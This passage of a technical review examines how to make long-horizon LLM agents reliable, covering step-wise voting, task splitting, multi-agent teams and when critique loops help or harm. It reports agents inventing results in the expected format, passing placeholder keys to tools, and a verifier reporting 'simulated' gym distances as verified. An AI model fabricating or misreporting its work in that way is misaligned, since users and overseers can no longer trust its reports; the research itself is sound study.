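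Pushkin and Abbé found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping. The puzzle has n red and n blue pieces in a row, with one empty cell between the colours. The pieces must swap sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a single piece of the other colour. Solving it takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. As in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle. The model received only the current board and had to return one move and the resulting board.

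On Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, the reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few of them o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. GPT-5.2 had such steps at n = 15. When the models made errors, they had usually chosen the right move but copied the board incorrectly. In a long row of identical pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. At one of its hardest steps, o4-mini chose the right move in all 50 sampled replies, which differed only in the board it wrote down.

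With 32 votes per step, o4-mini did about as well on the full step as when it only had to apply a move that the researchers supplied. Choosing the move was therefore not the obstacle. Here too, ordinary software could update the board without error, so an agent with tools would not have this problem. The experiment still shows what happens at any step where a model tends to make the same mistake each time.

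Voting helps little when the voters' errors share a cause. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority levels off at the share of cases in which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also equates the stability of n votes with correlation γ to that of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are only as stable as about ten independent ones.

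### Looking ahead at hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, called LEAD, uses the finding that GPT-5.2 could solve some hard moves when it reached them from an earlier position. On the 15-piece puzzle, they had the model predict eight moves at a time from different starting points. It got the hardest move right in 50% of attempts when it started at that move, in 74% when it started one move earlier, and in every attempt when it started two or three moves earlier.

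LEAD first prompts the agent n times for the current step, showing only the current board each time. If all the replies agree, the harness accepts the answer and moves on. If they disagree, it treats the step as hard and requests eight-move predictions, some from the current board and some from the board one move earlier. It rejects any prediction that contradicts a move already made and counts each remaining prediction's answer for the current step as a vote. Voting continues until one answer leads by three.

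The table gives the share of 50 runs that solved the whole puzzle. "Isolated steps" means one reply per step, and "with voting" means MAKER's rule with k = 3 but without red-flagging.

| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | Isolated steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
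| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 224 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 255 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 288 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces per side but only 20% of the time with 13, which takes fewer moves, so the number of moves cannot explain the results. Errors spread evenly across the steps would not produce this pattern. A model with 97% accuracy at each of 195 steps would finish 0.3% of the time without voting and 99% of the time with k = 3.

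LEAD helped most where voting failed completely, but it did worse than voting in one case, Qwen3 with 14 pieces per side. The exact percentages are uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper, with slightly different settings, reported 52% and 80% for LEAD on o4-mini's two larger puzzles and 87% for GPT-5.2 with 15 pieces. The two methods also don't use the same number of replies, since LEAD takes at least n per step and ordinary voting can stop after three. Pushkin and Abbé argue that more votes would not have closed the gap, and the formula supports them for steps where most replies make the same mistake.

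LEAD makes errors at hard steps less likely, but the harness never looks ahead if all n replies agree on a wrong answer. This is very unlikely when the model is wrong half the time, but at an error rate of 95%, 15 replies would all be wrong in 46% of cases. LEAD also can't undo a mistake once it has accepted it. It rejects predictions that disagree with earlier moves, so after a wrong move it favours predictions that repeat the error.

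### Work with no known plan and no exact match

MAKER's model, gpt-4.1-mini, is much less reliable when the difficulty lies in knowledge or judgement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers from it to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority was still wrong in 36% to 43% of cases, depending on the group of runs, or in 28% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Answers from the larger gpt-4.1 agreed more often, and at the same threshold the majority was wrong in 48% of cases. The data came from graduate students' coursework, with no record of the exact model versions. A smaller rerun with known versions again found that gpt-4.1's answers agreed more often than gpt-4.1-mini's but were no more accurate.

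Taking more samples cannot correct a model whose most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a 64-vote majority with a single answer on hard science questions and found that voting lowered small models' expected accuracy on most of them. With voting, a model almost always gets a question wrong if it would otherwise get it right 30% of the time. Voting can still raise the overall score by improving accuracy on other questions, but every step in a chain must be right.

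Reasoning can make the remaining errors less independent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, the chance that two wrong answers to a question matched was 77% with reasoning and 65% without. On open-ended mathematics problems, it was 51% with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the overall benefit from voting stayed about the same. Giving more weight to confident answers never beat a plain majority vote in 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

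Voting across different models might help, since they may make different errors. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different steps in Checkers Jumping, so they suggest combining models. The evidence from knowledge questions is less encouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often chose the same wrong answer, especially the more accurate ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The two tasks may differ because models learn the same misconceptions from similar training texts but make different errors when copying a long row of pieces.

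Voting is also harder for open-ended agents because two good replies rarely match. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on every action of an agent that used websites. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, and a model grouped actions that meant the same thing before the votes were counted. On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate action per step to 43.2% with ten, but ten candidates used almost ten times as many tokens. Adding more candidates did not raise success further. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 longer tasks on real websites, success fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20. Lee and colleagues think that equivalent actions probably still split the vote.

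An extra call that compared the candidates and chose one worked better, provided it was used only when the vote was close. With five candidates per step, this raised success to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. Those results use the best threshold for what counted as a close vote; the average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. Using the extra call at every step helped less, partly because it sometimes overruled a correct majority. Close votes in web agents, like disagreement in LEAD, show where extra work might change the decision.

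Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER that generates its own plan. To multiply large numbers, it repeatedly split the problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining their answers. Proposed splits seldom match word for word, so separate model calls voted on which of several proposals to use. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a first step towards handling tasks without a supplied plan, although multiplication can be divided in well-known ways and has a single correct answer.

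In the ports job, voting suits the steps where the model notes a passenger count from a page, because the right answer is a single number and the harness can count "2.9 million" and "2,900,000" as the same vote. It works less well for wording a query, since many different queries would do, and hardly at all for writing the final paragraph. Even for the passenger counts, voting corrects only reading mistakes. If the query for port B left out the year and the search returned the 2023 count, the model would read the same snippet each time, and every vote would be for 2.6 million.

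## Splitting open-ended work into sub-tasks

MAKER and LEAD worked from a complete strategy that people had written into the prompt. In research, travel planning, office work and most programming, no such strategy exists, so the agent must choose the sub-tasks itself. It can divide the work badly, and the result one sub-task passes to the next is rarely a single exact answer that a program could compare.

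### What the builder has to decide

A person can write the plan, or the model can write it before starting or as it works. If the ports job comes up every year, a person can write the plan once and correct any errors in it. ReAct has no separate plan, so it reacts quickly to each result but may not plan far ahead.

The builder also chooses how large each sub-task should be. MAKER used single moves, but open-ended work usually needs larger pieces, because information can be lost at every boundary between sub-tasks. In *Beyond Entangled Planning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) told the planning model to make each sub-task a meaningful unit, such as searching for flights, that may take several actions. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) allowed at most six sub-tasks per request, and most requests used two to four.

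A later sub-task can receive the full history of the earlier work, a summary of it, or a record with fixed fields. The full history omits nothing, but it is long and contains every earlier mistake. A summary is short, but the model writing it may omit something the later sub-task needs. A program can check a record with fixed fields, such as a number, its year, the page address and the sentence containing the number, but the record has no place for anything the builder did not foresee.

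The builder decides when the plan may change. A fixed plan fails if one of its assumptions is false. Revising the whole plan after every surprise uses extra tokens and can disturb parts of the work that were going well.

### Two tests of splitting

In Li and colleagues' method, Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), a supervisor turns the request into a graph of sub-tasks that shows which ones need results from others. For each sub-task, a planner writes a short plan and an executor carries it out. One language model fills all three roles, but the planner and executor are given only the sub-task's own history and the results it depends on. If something goes wrong, the planner revises only that sub-task's plan. After each batch of sub-tasks, the supervisor can reword or remove the remaining ones and add new ones.

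In one example, a user wanted a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois. The agent chose the cities first, then handled flights and hotels separately. When it found no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, it looked at other transport without redoing the hotel search. This saves work, but the two sub-tasks were not fully independent because the user's $1,900 budget covered both transport and hotels. A more expensive way home could make the chosen hotel unaffordable.

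Li and colleagues compared TDP with ReAct, with a plan written once and never revised, and with Plan-and-Act, which revises the whole plan when needed. One benchmark was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They report accuracy over all 100 questions and over the questions that the agent answered. Together, the two rates give the number of wrong answers:

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
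|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ReAct | 72 | 26 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plan written once | 55 | 18 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plan-and-Act | 57 | 10 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | TDP | 73 | 12 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Plan written once | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | Plan-and-Act | 48 | 11 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | TDP | 69 | 15 | 16 |

TDP gave about as many right answers as ReAct and roughly half as many wrong ones. The experiment measured task success, not hallucination, but wrong answers are its closest measure of hallucination. It is unclear whether TDP gave fewer wrong answers because it reasoned better or because it reached the 30-step limit on questions that ReAct answered wrongly. Li and colleagues reject selective answering as the explanation, but it remains possible given the number of unanswered questions. Either way, a user who prefers no answer to a false one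 would be better off with TDP.

The results on the other two benchmarks are less favourable to TDP. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, TDP scored 56.2 out of 100 with DeepSeek-V3.2, against 58.3 for ReAct. With GPT-4o, it scored 53.2 against 50.6. In TravelPlanner, TDP with DeepSeek-V3.2 met 32.5% of the users' hard constraints, more than double ReAct's 15%. But across 120 tasks, TDP produced only one plan that met every constraint when using DeepSeek-V3.2 and none when using GPT-4o, and no method produced more than three.

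Li and colleagues also report that TDP used up to 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V3.2, TDP generated about 1,750 tokens per question and Plan-and-Act about 9,900. The comparison doesn't count input tokens or include ReAct, the method closest to TDP in accuracy.

OneDayAgent gives a cleaner test because Zheng and colleagues switched splitting on and off within the same system. Their agent handles everyday requests, such as researching a topic and then editing a slide deck. It works through an ordered list of sub-tasks, each of which passes on a short answer and any files but not its history. A separate check compares the finished product with the original request and can trigger a repair. All four versions used the model GLM-5.2 on the same 104 tasks, and another model scored the results from 0 to 1:

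| Version | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls per task | Tasks scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 9 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 5 |

Splitting and checking each raised the score by 3.3 points out of 100 on its own, but splitting added over ten minutes per task and checking added about two. Together they raised the score by 5.0 points, less than the sum of their separate gains, so they probably fixed some of the same failures. The version with neither still scored higher than the version with both on 12 tasks. Every version also compressed long histories, so the agent that didn't split its work already had some protection against an overfull context. The benchmark includes criteria for factual accuracy, but Zheng and colleagues report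 only the overall score for this comparison, so it cannot show whether splitting reduced false statements.

### One continuous run with the same budget

Splitting raised OneDayAgent's tool calls by about 60%, so some of its gain may come from doing more work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled for this by fixing the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. It compared a single call that had the whole token budget with a chain in which a planner divided the question into ordered steps, each step received an equal share of the budget, and a final call combined the results.

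With 500 thinking tokens, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model correctly answered 38.3% of the questions in MuSiQue in a single run and 33.2% as a chain. On FRAMES, which also has questions that combine several facts, it scored 42.7% in a single run and 39.6% as a chain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on FRAMES as a chain, scoring 66.0% against 60.0% in a single run. Tran and Kiela caution that the Gemini budgets were hard to control, because single calls contained much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, while the chain's calls together contained more. The single run was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

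They explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single run's context, and M the message that one step passes to the next. The chain produces M from C, so M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model with the full context could write the message itself and then answer from the message alone, so its best possible error rate is no higher than the chain's. In the ports job, an agent can write the note from port B's page but cannot recover the page from the note alone.

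The theorem describes the best possible use of a context, and real models often fall short. If a context is long or full of irrelevant text, a message that keeps only the relevant part can be more useful than the full context. Tran and Kiela therefore expect splitting to become competitive as a single run makes poorer use of its context. The theorem also assumes that the chain starts from the same information as the single run. If an agent uses its extra calls to open more pages, it may find information that the single run lacked.

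### One agent or several

A builder can give each sub-task to a separate agent with its own context. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with several kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. All the designs had the same tools and matched reasoning budgets.

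The effect of using several agents depended on the task. On financial research, success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a coordinated team, because different agents could separately research news, company filings and operations. On crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% with one agent to 28.2% with a coordinated team and 17.0% with independent agents. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. On software repairs, success was 52.2% with one agent and 50.6% with a coordinated team.

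Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a coordinated team. These figures estimate, from token use in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. On average across all the benchmarks, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent agents 63.0% and a coordinated team 53.7%. The amplification factor by itself did not significantly predict success in the statistical model.

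The study also found that designs in which a coordinator or other agents checked the results made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. This suggests that the reduction came from comparing results rather than from dividing the work.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service with simulated customers. In the multi-agent team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and an adviser interpreted company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage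 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

Part of this loss may come from a flaw in the agent team's design. The orchestrator could not see what format the database tools required, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it. Other equal-budget comparisons listed in *PACE* (2026) also mostly favour simpler designs. In several, debating agents matched or did worse than a majority vote.

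### How long runs go wrong

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested where agents break down by increasing the number of sub-tasks in a task. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the agents ran on GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few sub-tasks in web tasks, and later in operating system and database tasks.

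The researchers sorted the failures into seven types, which can occur together:

- The agent misses a change in its environment, such as a command that failed.
- It misunderstands the instructions or fills a gap in them with a guess.
- It makes a false assumption, for example that every database table has a certain column.
- It plans badly, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer has finished.
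- It builds on an earlier error, as when one table wrongly includes deleted records and every later total uses it.
- It ignores a constraint that is still in its context.
- It loses information that no longer fits in its context.

Bad sub-plans and the two memory problems made up a substantial share of the failures. The two memory problems need different remedies. Suppose an agent has been told never to touch the payments tables and later proposes a change there. If the rule is still in the context, repeating it with each sub-task may help. If it has dropped out, the harness has to store it elsewhere. A language model assigned the failure types, and on 40 runs it agreed closely with a human expert (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The results show where splitting could help, but they don't establish that it does, because the experiment lengthened the tasks and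 did not compare split with unsplit work.

An agent can also fail when it has the right information in its context. In 72% of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues traced, evidence in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually an agent had the evidence in its context but never mentioned it (41 runs). In another 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

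An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief. Going back to the state before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it.

These judgements also come from a language model. The sample contains no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents ignore such evidence and still succeed.

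In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed an earlier classification, MAST, with 14 types of failure. They attributed 44.2% of failures to the design of the system, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to poor verification. Most of the runs used models from the GPT-4 period, so the shares may not hold for current agents. The categories also describe symptoms more than causes. Wang and colleagues applied the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs and found five kinds of origin, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and six corrupted hand-offs, so a builder cannot tell from the label alone what the verifier should have checked.

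### Errors that splitting creates

Some errors can occur only when work is divided. The most basic is a wrong split, in which the sub-tasks do not add up to the request, and the result is wrong even if every agent does its part well. In ten of the 95 runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents answering never saw the real question.

A constraint can also get lost when the planner rewrites the request as sub-tasks. The original request in the ports job is for ferry passengers in 2024. If the planner writes the sub-task as "port B's latest passenger count", an agent that returns the 2023 count of 2.6 million has followed its instructions. Checking that answer against the original request would catch the error, but checking it against the sub-task's description would not.

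Sub-tasks also put pressure on agents to produce a result, and an agent that cannot find one may invent one in the expected format. Wang and colleagues found that fabrication was the original fault in 39% of the CaptainAgent runs they studied, but in only 7% of the Magentic-One runs. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of experts, while Magentic-One has a fixed team. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success anyway.

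OneDayAgent handled a failed sub-task better in one of its published examples. The sub-task of editing a slide deck stopped with a file error, and the agent reported the failure when it combined the results. The final check then found that the edited deck was missing, and the repair step produced it. For this to work, the hand-off format must allow "not done" or "not found" as a valid result.

A false summary is harder to catch because it looks like a finished result. Suppose port C's page gives a count only for January to June 2024, 0.6 million passengers. The error could then pass through the ports job like this:

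1. The agent doubles the half-year count and notes "about 1.2 million, estimated from the first half of the year". The true count is 1.4 million, because July and August are the busiest months.
2. The harness asks for a one-line summary, and the model writes "Port C, 2024: 1.2 million, port website". The word "estimated" has disappeared.
3. The next step adds 4.2, 2.9 and 1.2 correctly and gets 8.3 million instead of 8.5 million.
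4. The writing step reports the total and cites the port's website for a number that is not on it.

Nothing in the context of either of the last two steps shows that 1.2 million is an estimate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in forecasting, where later stages gave a confident probability without checking that earlier stages had found any real evidence.

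A stricter record would catch the error at step 2. If the hand-off had to include the exact sentence containing the number, a program could search the saved page for that sentence and would find no match, because no sentence there contains 1.2 million. Wang and colleagues judged recording the source of each stored fact to be the most direct remedy in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other control. An agent doing the whole task in one continuous run would still have "estimated" in its context when it wrote the paragraph, so it could use the word, though agents in the failed runs often ignored contrary evidence.

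### Where to split

Even when a task is split well, errors in the hand-offs can outweigh the accuracy gained by splitting it. Suppose a single run gets all three passenger counts right 80% of the time, and a separate search with a clean context gets each one right 95% of the time. Three independent searches would all succeed 86% of the time. If each hand-off also loses or distorts something essential 3% of the time, the success rate falls to (0.95 × 0.97)^3, or 78%, which is worse than the single run. In this example, splitting helps only if fewer than about 2.3% of hand-offs go wrong.

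The three port searches are good candidates for separate sub-tasks because none needs the result of another, and a program can check most of what each one returns. It makes less sense to split a single search further, with one agent wording the query, another choosing the page and a third reading the number. To judge whether a page is the right one, an agent needs to know both what the query was looking for and what the page contains.

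Programming can be divided on the same basis. Two agents can write separate modules if the builder has fixed the interface between them and has tests for both sides. A repair that affects shared code is safer in one run, since each change may alter what the next one has to do. The same applies to handling a customer conversation or planning a trip with a single budget. If the whole job fits comfortably in the context and the model already does it well, splitting it can improve little.

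A small change to the request can turn a good split into a bad one. Someone who sails from port A to port B may appear in both ports' counts. If the user wants each journey counted only once, even accurate totals for the three ports are not enough. The searches would have to return passenger numbers by route, and the planner would have to specify this before starting them.

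## Working out whether a critique step will help or harm

Some wrong numbers will get through however a builder splits the ports job. The usual remedy is a critique step, but it can also turn a right number into a wrong one. Whether it helps on balance depends on three rates, which a builder can measure by running the same tasks with and without it.

### Repairs minus damage

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks twice, once without a critic and once with one. Every task falls into one of four cells:

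| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without the critic | still wrong | repaired |
| Succeeds without the critic | damaged | still right |

Let p now stand for the failure rate without the critic (in earlier sections it stood for accuracy). The repair rate r is the share of failures that become successes, and the damage rate d is the share of successes that become failures. Repaired tasks then make up p·r of all tasks and damaged ones (1 − p)·d, so the success rate changes by

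p·r − (1 − p)·d

Suppose a critic repairs 15% of wrong answers (r = 0.15) and spoils 5% of right ones (d = 0.05). If an agent succeeds on 80 of the 100 tasks, the critic repairs an average of 3 of its 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of its 80 right ones, so its success rate falls to 79%. If an agent succeeds on 50 tasks, the critic repairs an average of 7.5 wrong answers and spoils 2.5 right ones, so its success rate rises to 55%. The stronger agent does worse because it has four times as many right answers as wrong ones, and the critic is only three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

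The critic has no net effect when p·r = (1 − p)·d, or p = d/(r + d). Here that is 0.05/0.20, or 25%, so the critic helps an agent that fails more often than this and harms one that fails less often.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states the same condition as a multiplier. A critique step breaks even when its repair rate is 3 times its damage rate for an agent that is right 75% of the time, and 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a critic that damages more than one right answer in 19 does net harm even if it repairs every wrong one.

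The net change in tasks solved does not show how often a critique step repairs wrong answers or how often it spoils correct ones, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. A gain of two tasks can come from 3 repairs and 1 loss, or from 20 repairs and 18 losses. The second critic would do much more harm on easier work, where more of the initial answers are already correct.

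The rates at which a model corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones depend on more than the model. Reitich gave each of two models the other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. With Mistral's solutions in its context, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its own 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. Mistral, given Llama's solutions, corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones. The mix of tasks also matters. For Mistral with Llama's solutions, average rates predicted accuracy on new problems to within a point when the mix of difficulty stayed the same, but were off by about 7 points when all the problems had the same difficulty. Using separate rates for each difficulty level roughly halved that error.

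A builder who switches to a stronger model has to measure again whether the critique step helps. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of those of a stronger DeepSeek model. Rechecking often fixes a calculation mistake but seldom fixes a wrong approach to the problem. A stronger model may therefore make fewer errors but correct a smaller share of them.

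The basic formula gives equal weight to fixing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a version that multiplies the damage by a chosen weight and subtracts the cost of the extra calls. If spoiling a right number is three times as bad as leaving a wrong one, the break-even failure rate in the example rises from 25% to 50%, before counting the cost of the calls.

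### Repeating the critique

In a loop, the revised answers go through the same step again. If a is the share of right answers before a round, the share afterwards consists of the right answers that survive and the wrong ones that the round repairs:

a·(1 − d) + (1 − a)·r

The share stops changing when repairs equal losses, at a = r/(r + d). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that each round multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − r − d. In the example the level is 75% and the multiplier is 0.8:

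| Rounds of critique | Agent starting at 80% | Agent starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.0% |
| 3 | 77.6% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 66.8% |
| 10 | 75.5% | 72.3% |

Accuracy eventually settles at 100% minus the break-even failure rate, so a loop that lowers an agent's accuracy in the first round keeps lowering it in later rounds. Individual answers keep changing even at 75% accuracy, because each further round corrects 3.75% of all answers and spoils another 3.75%.

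If d is zero, accuracy approaches 100% over repeated rounds, however small r is. A perfect verifier would make d zero by stopping the model from revising right answers. With r = 0.15, the agent's accuracy would then rise from 50% to 90% in ten rounds.

Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3's accuracy converged on the same level whatever starting accuracy they set, from 0% to 100%. Adding "Are you sure?" to the prompt lowered that level to below the model's starting accuracy on school mathematics, so accuracy fell with each round.

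### When the rates change

The theory assumes that the model sees only its latest answer in each round and that each question's repair and damage rates stay fixed. To predict accuracy on a whole set of questions, it also assumes that the average rates stay constant. They were nearly constant for Llama 3, but they can change when the rates differ between questions. Suppose half the wrong answers each have a 30% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The average repair rate is 15% in the first round, 12% in the second and 10% in the third, because a growing share of the answers that are still wrong cannot be repaired.

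Program repair seems to work this way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on code that failed its tests. A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain. In about 38% of the cases that never recovered, the model wrote the same wrong program ten times. Showing the model the full history, which departs from the first assumption, raised that share to about 49% but did not improve the recovery rate.

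The theory can fail even when the loop sees only the latest version. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to fix bugs in programs, one edit at a time, without tests or history. The model repaired 6.2% of wrong versions in runs that began with a correct program, but only 2.3% in runs that began with an incorrect one. A single repair rate doesn't account for the fact that some wrong programs can be much further from correct than others.

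The same problem arises when a builder combines the measured rates of two different steps. Reitich predicted the result of two successive steps from their separate rates. The predictions were close on average, but for one group of tasks a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) applied the same accounting to a critic that interrupts an agent during a run instead of reviewing a finished answer. They trained the critic, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict failure, using 7,636 steps from earlier runs and the final outcome of each run.

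The critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training, which means it gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success about 94% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system intervened in one of two ways. Rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. Append left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The researchers tried each method with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated scores, adjusted to better match observed failure rates. An agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions.

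They tested three models on HotpotQA, on 30 tasks from GAIA (general-assistant work with web pages and tools), and on 202 tasks from ALFWorld (a simulated household). The table gives average success rates, with the best and worst of the four variants:

| Benchmark | Model | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
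| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No variant beat the plain agent on HotpotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 to 29 points on HotpotQA and 30 or more on GAIA. The one clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the plain agent nearly always failed, and it was smaller than the roughly 4 points that the experiment could reliably detect.

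### Why predicting failure did not prevent it

AUROC measures how well the critic ranks runs that continue undisturbed. It contains no information about what an agent does after an interruption.

In every loss that Vasudev and colleagues traced, the plain agent had succeeded within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can mean "ghost man". The plain agent immediately and correctly answered "gweilo". With the critic, after three interventions, the agent gave Chinese characters instead of the English term and failed. In another run, the agent had the answer at once, but the critic sent it to search and then objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax's HotpotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

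The standard warning was a request to reconsider that did not identify a mistake. When the agent's own model wrote a more specific message instead, Qwen's success rate with calibrated warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Better timing of rollbacks made little difference. On HotpotQA, Qwen had a 51% success rate when the critic chose when to roll back, and 49% when rollbacks came at random moments but at the same rate. A rule that allowed no rollback until after step 5 gave 53%. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no better at predicting failure than the small one, probably because the training data were too narrow.

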